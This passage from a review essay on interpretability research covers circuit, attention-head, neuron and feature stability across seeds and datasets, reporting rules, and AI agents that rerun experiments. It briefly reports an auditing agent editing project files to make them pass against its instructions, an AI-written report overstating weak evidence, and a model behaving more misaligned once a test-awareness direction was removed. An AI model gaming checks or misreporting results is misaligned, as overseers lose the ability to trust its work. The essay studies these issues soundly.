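The claim "GPT-2 small has three name mover heads" is about one set of weights, so a retrained network without such heads wouldn't contradict it. Similarly, a company that wants to know how the model it is about to release works doesn't need to study a second training run. But someone who claims that transformers use name mover heads to identify indirect objects is generalizing from one model.

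In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) calls research on a single case idiographic and research that aims at general conclusions nomothetic. Trott thinks that interpretability mostly aims at general conclusions but that it has no agreed way to decide which other models a finding about GPT-2 should apply to.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ran its circuit search with three seeds and different subsets of the data, and reports an overlap of 0.8 to 1.0 between the resulting circuits. This is good evidence that the circuit doesn't depend on the sample. The paper calls it a comparison with random initializations, but the seeds applied to the search, not to training, so a retrained model might still have a different circuit.

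### New sentences, same model

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much a circuit changes when only the sentences used to find it change. It tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the Mary-and-John task, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are" to match a noun). For each combination of model and task, it made 100 datasets by drawing from the original with replacement, so that some sentences appeared several times and others not at all, and ran the discovery method EAP-IG on each. On average, two circuits shared 56.1% of the connections that appeared in at least one of them. With that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections each would have about 72 in common.

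To find the cause, they measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on each sentence. The standard deviation across sentences was often about half the average effect. With the faster estimates that discovery methods use, it often exceeded the average effect. Discovery methods average these noisy scores and keep the connections with the highest averages, so a few sentences can determine whether a borderline connection stays in.

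Some of these circuits were poor explanations. Across the 100-dataset tests, they disagreed with the full model on 44% of inputs on average. When a circuit often disagrees with the model, its instability is weak evidence that a faithful circuit would be unstable too. Méloux and colleagues also acknowledge that they counted all connections equally, which could hide a stable core. Makou and colleagues found such a core in most of the models they tested on copying.

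Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, trace part of the variation to how EAP-IG scores a connection. The method changes the input from the corrupted sentence to the clean one in $K$ small steps. Let $a^k$ be an activation after $k$ steps, and $g_k$ the sensitivity of the output to it at that point. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average sensitivity. Their own method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each step by the sensitivity at that step:

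$$\text{EAP-IG: } (a^K - a^0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k \qquad\qquad \text{CEAP: } \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k)$$

Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first step, where the sensitivity is 0.1, and by 1 in the second, where the sensitivity is 1.0. CEAP gives $0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9$. EAP-IG gives $10 \times 0.55 = 5.5$, because it treats the rise as evenly spread over the two steps. When Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 sentences for each task, CEAP's circuits overlapped across sets at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. So some of the instability came from the attribution method, not the model.

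Even with CEAP, the circuits found for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small depended on the sentence template. They fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and hardly any between them. Training models with mostly zero weights didn't clearly help, because circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks.

Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be infeasible to find one comprehensive circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it "impossible", which is too strong for evidence from a limited set of templates and mostly small models. Méloux and colleagues got a much higher overlap, 0.799, when they paraphrased prompts for the Mary-and-John and Greater-Than tasks. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues'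 finding that circuits depended on the template in those tasks too. One possible reason is that Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single sentences, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits based on averages over whole datasets.

Wu and colleagues found a less worrying explanation for the extreme faithfulness scores on single sentences, such as the scores of thousands of percent that Miller and colleagues reported. Faithfulness is the circuit's effect divided by the full model's effect. If the model barely prefers one answer, the divisor is close to zero, so even a small difference between circuit and model produces an enormous score. The worst scores tended to come from such sentences, where the absolute difference was usually smaller than elsewhere.

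The discovery method can affect which circuit is found more than the task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, whereas EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Before concluding that two models use different mechanisms, a researcher should therefore check that the same method found both circuits.

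### Attention heads in retrained models

Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so head 3 in one network may have the same function as head 7 in another, and comparing heads between training runs requires a way to match them. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched heads by where they attend. They trained 1,210 networks across 26 transformer designs, with 2 to 12 layers and up to 124 million parameters. They used five seeds for each of the two 12-layer designs and 50 for each of the smaller ones.

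For a head $h$ in network $m$, they looked for the most similar head in the same layer of each other network, and averaged the similarities:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\bar s(h,h').$$

Here $N$ is the number of networks, $h'$ ranges over the heads in that layer of network $n$, and $\bar s$ is the average cosine similarity of the two heads' attention patterns on 100 prompts. A score of 1 means that every other network has a head with the same pattern in that layer.

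Heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one eight-layer design, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again in the last layers. The dip was larger in deeper networks and with longer prompts. Allowing heads to be matched with heads in other layers raised the scores only slightly.

Stability also depended on the training method. Bali and colleagues trained a second set of networks with AdamW, an optimizer that applies weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at each step. This made heads in the 8- and 12-layer networks considerably more stable across training runs but hardly changed how well the networks predicted text.

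Part of the dip in the middle layers may come from how similarity was measured. Heads in the early and late layers resembled others in their own layer more than middle heads did. If all the heads in a layer attend in nearly the same way, almost any of them is a good match, so a score near 1.0 doesn't show that a specialized head recurs. The score also doesn't measure what a head copies from the tokens it attends to. Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more stable than the heads, but they used a different similarity index for it, so the two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable.

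They warn that circuits nobody has checked across training runs "risk being stochastic artifacts". This is a fair warning, but only about general claims.

Networks can also develop the same kind of head in different places. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) compared three training runs that began from the same random weights. The runs had no induction heads or previous-token heads in common. When the runs began with weights from a network that already had induction heads, these heads ended up in nearly the same positions, with an overlap of 0.83 to 0.87.

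### When heads appear, and what they do together

Trott distinguishes several ways two networks could have "the same" head: the heads could perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, occupy the same position, interact with the same kinds of components, or have similar weights. Trott compared the timing and position of previous-token heads in the Pythia models, using nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At 16 points in each network's training, Trott measured how much the heads attended to the previous token.

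The timing was very regular. In all four sizes, strong attention to the previous token emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. The curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those for different sizes 0.95. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier, and their strongest heads attended more to the previous token. The heads' positions varied more than their timing. In the smallest model, for example, the heads tended to form in layer 3 with some seeds and layer 4 with others.

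A correlation of 0.99 is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two curves that stay low and then rise at about the same time will correlate strongly. Most of the measurements came from the first 1,000 steps, so Trott could have missed later differences in timing. Trott also points out that heads that attend to the previous token may still differ in their effect on the model's predictions.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested function by following the Mary-and-John task through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual heads changed function during training. In the smallest of these models, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion, while other heads maintained the model's performance on the task.

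The algorithm changed much less. At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues tested the three steps of detecting the repeated name, steering the heads that write the answer, and writing the answer. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the heads with the proposed role by the effect of ablating every head that could contribute to that step. This ratio was generally above 50% for all three steps and above 70% for writing the answer, and it stayed fairly constant once the circuit had formed.

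This is better evidence for a claim about roles than for a list of specific heads, but other parts of the computation could still have changed. The 160-million-parameter model also worked without duplicate token heads, and heads that lower the logits of names they attend to hurt GPT-2 small's performance but helped the Pythia models. Tigges and colleagues compared checkpoints and sizes within one family of models that share an architecture and training text, so their results don't show how often a new seed would produce the same algorithm. In the permutation networks, the best explanation fitted only about half of the seeds.

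### Neurons and autoencoder features

Single neurons recur much less often. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds of GPT-2 in two sizes, and also studied Pythia-160M. They ran the networks on 100 million tokens and looked for pairs of neurons in different networks that were active on the same text. Some correlation arises by chance, so they subtracted the best correlation they got after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer. They called a neuron universal if its average correlation with its best matches exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5.

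In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The share was similar in Pythia-160M but was 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Many of the universal neurons had a clear meaning: some responded to a particular letter, and one to medical text. Gurnee and colleagues say there is no principled reason for the 0.5 cutoff, so the percentages are only a rough guide. The test also misses a property that one network represents with a single neuron and another spreads over many.

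Universal neurons may be disproportionately important. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that they form early in training and usually remain universal. Ablating them changed the model's predictions, while ablating all the others had little effect. The second result is surprising if the others make up more than 95% of the neurons, and is worth replicating.

Researchers can test whether a sparse autoencoder's feature reflects something in the language model or depends on the autoencoder's random seed by keeping the model fixed and retraining only the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They matched features between the two autoencoders and counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine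 similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match. In Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared, compared with 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large.

Training with more seeds reduced the share of unmatched features, but about 35% of the features in one Pythia-160M autoencoder still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had convincing labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well the label predicted the feature's activity. A good label is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same feature.

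In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The recurrence figures aren't directly comparable with those from Paulo and Belrose, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differed.

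Together, the unstable features covered roughly the same region of the activations in every run, so they weren't just noise. Their individual directions differed, much as two people might draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data, where features that shared a two-dimensional plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while unconstrained features nearly always did. A claim about the region can therefore hold across seeds even when a claim about one direction in it doesn't.

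They also ran a null control on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of its features were stable, although many still received labels that scored well, so the stability test revealed a problem that the label scores did not. But a stable feature can still have a wrong label or play no part in the model's answers.

### What five seeds can show

The calculation for 300 test sentences also works for training runs. Suppose a researcher finds a mechanism in five out of five networks. If it occurs in a share $p$ of all runs, setting $p^5$ to 5% gives

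$$p = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55,$$

so the researcher can say with 95% confidence only that the mechanism occurs in more than about 55% of runs. Stronger claims need many more seeds:

| Seeds tested, all with the mechanism | Share of runs shown, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | More than 5% |
| 3 | More than 37% |
| 5 | More than 55% |
| 10 | More than 74% |
| 29 | More than 90% |
| 59 | More than 95% |

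These figures assume that every network passes. If one fails, showing 90% takes 46 networks instead of 29.

Training a model with five different seeds can refute a claim that a mechanism recurs much more easily than it can establish one. If a mechanism occurs in only half of all runs, the chance that at least one of the five lacks it is $1 - 0.5^5$, or about 97%. A study this small can therefore severely test the claim that a recipe nearly always produces a mechanism against the alternative that it often doesn't, but it would probably miss a failure rate of 5%.

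The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. The networks that inherited their induction heads were not, because they started from weights that already contained the heads. Five models fine-tuned from the same base model may likewise share a mechanism because they inherited it, so they would provide little evidence about whether models trained from scratch would develop it.

### When nobody can afford a second run

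One objection to requiring many training runs is that they cost too much. Developers usually train a large model once, and few outsiders could afford to train it at all. If every mechanistic claim needed 29 seeds, nobody could publish such claims about the models that matter most.

But claims about one released model don't require retraining it with new seeds. The objection applies only to general claims, and Trott replies that whether findings generalize is still an important question for the field, even if it is hard to investigate. Researchers who can't retrain a model can still report what they found in it, without extending the claim to models they haven't tested.

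Another objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model, so nobody will need to generalize. Trott thinks researchers would still want to know which models share a mechanism and why. But if the tools are reliable, someone responsible for a particular model would find a fresh analysis more useful than a prediction from older models. The variation between discovery methods is a reason to doubt that the tools are reliable yet.

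Researchers can also test a claim on many seeds by using networks that others have already trained. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Bali and colleagues released the weights of all their networks.

Even so, finding a mechanism in all ten seeds at one size shows only that it occurs in more than 74% of such runs. Pooling all 50 runs would raise this to 94%, but that figure would apply to the mix of sizes, not to each size. The networks are also small (Trott's largest had 410 million parameters), so they can't be used to study mechanisms that only large models develop.

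Testing many released models, as Maar and colleagues did with 23 for rhymes, covers larger models and different training recipes. But with one network per recipe, a researcher can't tell whether two models differ because of the recipe or the seed. Researchers can combine the two approaches by finding a mechanism that appears in nearly every seed of several small models, predicting that it will also appear in a large one, and testing the prediction on the single copy that exists. A failure would show that the claim doesn't extend to that model, and a success would support extending it but wouldn't show how often the mechanism would appear if the developer trained the model again.

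## Reporting and checking rules that would let results accumulate

Researchers can use results from small models to predict what a large model contains only if the earlier papers report enough to build on. Results accumulate when later researchers can reuse, compare or refute them without redoing the original work. Research on modular addition nearly meets this standard, since Zhong and colleagues could write a rival to the published formula, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could download the disputed networks and measure them again. Faithfulness scores for circuits accumulate much less well, because papers test circuits in such different ways that a reader can't rank circuits by their published scores.

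Several groups have proposed rules to improve this. There is little direct evidence so far that any of the rules works.

### A checklist and a list of assumptions

Joshi and colleagues offer authors a seven-item checklist, aimed mainly at claims whose wording goes beyond the method. Here it is filled in for the invented patching result in which head A restored half of the gap between two sentences:

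| Item | Answer for the claim "head A copies the name" |
|---|---|
| What I am measuring | Change in the logit difference when I patch head A |
| Evidence my method provides | Intervention |
| Evidence my claim requires | Counterfactual, because "copies" describes the head's function |
| Does the method match the claim? | No, so I should test further or write "affects the choice of name" |
| Alternatives not ruled out | Head A may pass on the name's position while another head does the copying |
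| What I varied to test robustness | Nothing yet |
| Where the claim applies, and not beyond | GPT-2 small, this pair of sentences |

Filling in the checklist takes a few minutes, unless the answers reveal that an experiment is missing. The last three items are the most useful here. An author can pass the check on wording by replacing "copies" with "affects", which makes the sentence accurate but adds nothing to what we know about the head. But if an author reports that they varied nothing, the next researcher can see which experiment to run.

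However, authors would be grading their own work, and the annotators in the audit by Joshi and colleagues often disagreed about how strong a claim a phrase makes, so two careful authors could fill in the checklist differently. Joshi and colleagues do not report testing whether the checklist changes what authors write.

Lin and Liu address a different failure, in which researchers offer a good validation score as proof of a cause. Their remedy comes from econometrics, where researchers who claim a causal effect state the assumptions behind it. Interpretability researchers would have to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. In a numbered section of the main text, they would list their assumptions and explain how the conclusions would change if those assumptions failed.

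Authors would also have to test or stress at least one core assumption. The detailed version of the rule is looser, because they could comply by stating what finding would count against each core assumption, without running any extra experiments.

Lin and Liu apply their rule to the Mary-and-John circuit. Wang and colleagues would have had to state that the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu complain that Wang and colleagues never engaged with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel circuits, but Makelov and colleagues published a year after Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had also found backup heads and reported that their circuit failed their own test for missing parts. In this case the rule would mainly have made known weaknesses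 easier to find.

Papers that attribute behaviour to single sparse autoencoder features assume that the autoencoder finds the model's own features. In 2025, Leask and others trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the larger one's features were absent from the smaller one. If the earlier papers had listed the assumption, someone might have run this experiment sooner.

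### Thresholds fixed before the analysis

Researchers can also rescue a failed claim by weakening it after they see the results. To prevent this, McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four numerical thresholds before the analysis. The main network was a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters. It reads a sequence of brackets and reports, at each position, the type of bracket, how many brackets are still open, and whether the sequence has broken the rules. McCann wrote a specification of what each part does, then compared it with the network and with four retrained copies:

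| What had to match | Threshold | Original network | Four retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs (average divergence) | Below 0.0001 | 0.000174, fail | Three pass, one fails |
| Weights (largest mean squared difference) | Below 0.001 | 0, pass | 0.264 to 0.298, all fail |
| Effects of patching (correlation of predicted and measured) | Above 0.99 | 0.9996, pass | 0.52 to 0.69, all fail |
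| Effects of ablation (correlation of predicted and measured) | Above 0.99 | 0.9997, pass | Same measurement as for patching |

The claim about outputs missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74 on the original network. McCann reported the miss and traced most of it to the count of open brackets, where the network spreads its probability over neighbouring numbers. The test also had some power to catch errors, since the divergence became almost a thousand times larger when McCann damaged the part of the network that outputs the count.

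The three passes in that column are uninformative, as McCann acknowledges. The specification was the trained network rewritten in a simpler form with labels, so the weights had to match. The patching and ablation results also had to match, because McCann predicted them with a method that is mathematically guaranteed to give the measured effect, apart from rounding. McCann had originally planned to predict the effects from gradients, but switched methods because the correlations between those predictions and the measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59 across five networks.

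A fixed threshold therefore offers little protection if the author can change what is measured. McCann describes a change to the training penalty as the project's only deviation from the plan, but also reports three other changes: the new prediction method, a specification built from trained weights instead of written by hand, and a test on 10 million samples instead of 100 million. Because McCann disclosed these changes, readers can give the passing results less weight.

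The failures on the retrained networks were more useful because they led McCann to look for a simple difference between networks trained with different seeds. A rotation of the activations accounted for much of that difference. In the middle and later layers of Pythia-70m, an autoencoder trained on one network reconstructed another network's activations less accurately than always guessing their average would. After one rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance across the layers tested.

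### What preregistration did in psychology

Psychologists have tried committing to their plans in advance on a much larger scale. In preregistration, researchers publicly post their hypotheses and planned analysis before they collect data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The ordinary papers reported support for their first hypothesis 96% of the time, and the registered reports 44%. Many of the registered reports were replications, but the rate among the rest was only 50%. The most likely explanation is that the format gets negative results published that authors or journals would otherwise have dropped. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.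 The comparison doesn't show that the positive findings in registered reports are more often true.

Preregistration seems to bind researchers less when no journal reviews the plan. Claesen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Dream to Reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies in one leading journal. Only two followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed every deviation and nine disclosed none.

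Preregistration offers less assurance in interpretability than in psychology. Psychologists usually have to recruit participants, so the data don't exist when they register a plan. But anyone can download GPT-2 small and run an experiment before writing the "plan", so a dated document is much weaker evidence that the prediction came first. Interpretability researchers could get closer to the psychologists' situation by committing to a test on networks that they will later train with new seeds, or on a model that a company hasn't released yet. Other people can often rerun interpretability experiments easily on the same model, which makes selective reporting easier to catch after publication than it is in psychology.

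### Public review and claims traced to their sources

Many corrections in interpretability appear in forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where later readers may never find them. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform on which anyone could attach a replication, an objection or a failed experiment to a published claim at any time. Users would also debate proposed guidelines, citing evidence for and against each. Checking other people's work does little for a researcher's career, so the platform would give contributors public credit for reviews and partial results.

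The platform would also record what each claim depends on, down to the particular experiment or plot. If one of a claim's assumptions turned out to be false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. These alerts could help because researchers sometimes judge new discovery methods by whether they recover published circuits. Someone using the Mary-and-John circuit for this would want to know that it lacks the connections from a second "Mary".

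Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents could trace all these dependencies while humans check the results. They cite precedents for shared standards, such as the list of details that biologists report about microarray experiments so that others can interpret and reproduce them. But the platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues say that nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice.

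Their main example is the dispute over how networks combine permutations. A platform might have brought the two accounts together sooner. But resolving the dispute took a new theory and a control experiment on networks that couldn't be using cosets, and someone would still have had to do that work.

### AI agents that rerun experiments

AI agents can already do some of the checking. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an agent that reads an interpretability project's plan, report and code, reruns the experiments, and answers yes-or-no questions about the project. They tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and ten by humans. More than 90% failed at least one question about reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one about whether the evidence, methods and conclusions fit together.

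These rates are high partly because the test was strict. The agent evaluated each project three times, and a project failed a question if it failed in any of the three. Some failures, such as repeated blocks of code, have no bearing on whether a claim is true, but others were serious. One AI-written report concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit had retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A human-written project lacked the code for two of the experiments in its paper.

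Three of the paper's authors served as the human judges, one per project. They agreed with the agent on more than 80% of the questions. Agreement fell to about 45% when the agent could only read the report, or could read the code but not run it. The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that the judges found and reported 51 that they hadn't. The judges rated the agent's assessments above 4.7 out of 5. Ratings from independent experts would be more convincing, especially since some of the 51 reflect different readings of the questions.

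The agent usually needed less than half an hour for an AI-written project and about an hour for a human-written one, while the judges took 2.2 hours on average. It also needed supervision, because in early runs it sometimes edited a project's files to make the project pass, against its instructions.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Mechanist*. They gave AI systems claims from 16 recent interpretability papers, without the papers or their code, so each system had to design its own experiments. Three human experts gave the paper's own system, also called Mechanist, average scores of 87% for its use of data, 83% for experimental design, 92% for execution and 87% for analysis. The experts and two AI judges all ranked it above the general-purpose agent Claude Code and the earlier system AI Scientist.

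These percentages measure how soundly the system worked, not the share of claims it reproduced. A system could earn marks for a result that contradicted the original paper if it explained the difference plausibly. A newly designed experiment can show whether a claim holds beyond the original code. But a claim may fail such a test because the system made a mistake. In one case, Claude Code used a different steering method from the one the experiment required.

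*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports how often agents could reproduce results from machine learning papers in general. It used 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and fixed in advance which result an agent had to reproduce and how closely. When a paper came with code, data and trained weights, the best agent reproduced 41% of the results. The best rate was 27% when the weights were missing and 15% when the code was missing. An AI model graded the runs from their logs and outputs, and its verdicts matched those of three human graders fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect.

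A failed run in this test is weak evidence against a paper. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, and the agents' most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so other models might do better. The drop from 41% to 15% suggests that releasing code and weights makes checking easier, although the papers in the three groups may differ in other ways. Releasing them is easy for a study of a small public model. A company that studies its own commercial model rarely releases the weights, so outsiders usually can't rerun its experiments.

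### Judging methods by their usefulness

Some researchers would put less effort into establishing mechanisms. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) explains that Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can test today and which stand in for a larger goal, such as making advanced AI safe. In a companion post, the team added that interpretability can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding.

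This approach makes claims easier to falsify. If a researcher claims that a tool detects harmful requests better than a simple classifier, anyone can run both on new requests and count the errors. This test can quickly show that the claim is false, and it doesn't require people to agree on what "represents" means.

But a useful result can still depend on a claim about the model's internals. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a reply that mostly supports the pragmatic approach, describes a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to 8% when researchers removed a direction associated with awareness of being tested. The reply calls 8% the more believable figure. That is reasonable if the direction tracks this awareness, but the 8% would be misleading if removing the direction simply damaged the model. Removing random directions of the same size would help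 distinguish these two explanations.

The same reply points out that the team doesn't explain how to notice when a proxy task has stopped tracking the real goal. Joshi and colleagues similarly argue that success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations under which the method would pass the proxy but fail at the goal. They cite evidence that classifiers built on autoencoder features fail when the text changes. Claims of usefulness therefore need a stated scope, just as claims about mechanisms do. A paper that claims "this monitor works" should state the model, the kinds of text, the baseline the monitor beat and its rate of false alarms.

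Another worry is that proxy tasks will steer researchers away from important work. One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before working them out.

### Whether short explanations exist

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt that there are compact mechanisms to find. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. They argue that if such a short explanation captured the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far simpler model. A shorter description has to leave something out, and they expect this to be the unusual cases, where safety problems often arise.

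Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's record. For example, a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months to find components involved in one task, and these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules.

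The argument about size is strong against anyone who promises to explain a whole language model in a paragraph, but weaker against claims about single behaviours. A model could need terabytes because it has a vast number of behaviours, even if some of them have short explanations. For example, a short formula predicts most of the output of the network that adds modulo 113. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because the Mary-and-John circuit failed on some ordinary sentences and its average score hid those failures. Studying larger patterns doesn't avoid this problem, because someone who claims that a direction controls honesty still has to show on which prompts it does so.

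Potts (2025) is more hopeful in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Potts notes that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people designed them and can inspect them completely. Potts also argues that deep causal theories always lead to new techniques and products eventually. For example, the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design better alternatives to the transformer.

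"Always" is too strong, and Potts concedes that interpretability had not yet produced a clear success for safety. When a version of GPT-4o flattered its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and, as far as the public knows, fixed it without finding any circuit. Anthropic has since included interpretability in its assessments of new models, but that doesn't establish that the resulting claims are correct.

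Potts wants the field to stay "creative" and "chaotic", and others fear that formal rules would slow exploration or reward authors for filling in forms. Lin and Liu accept that sections on assumptions could become boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for it. McCann's only informative result on the original network was a failure, which shows that counting passes can mislead. Lan and colleagues would therefore keep guidelines to the minimum necessary and let the community remove any that prove arbitrary.

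The rules also burden exploration less if they apply only when a claim is published. A researcher looking through a model for ideas has no claim to register and no threshold to set. If they then publish "head A copies names", they are asking others to rely on that claim, and should already have run the experiments needed to fill in the checklist.
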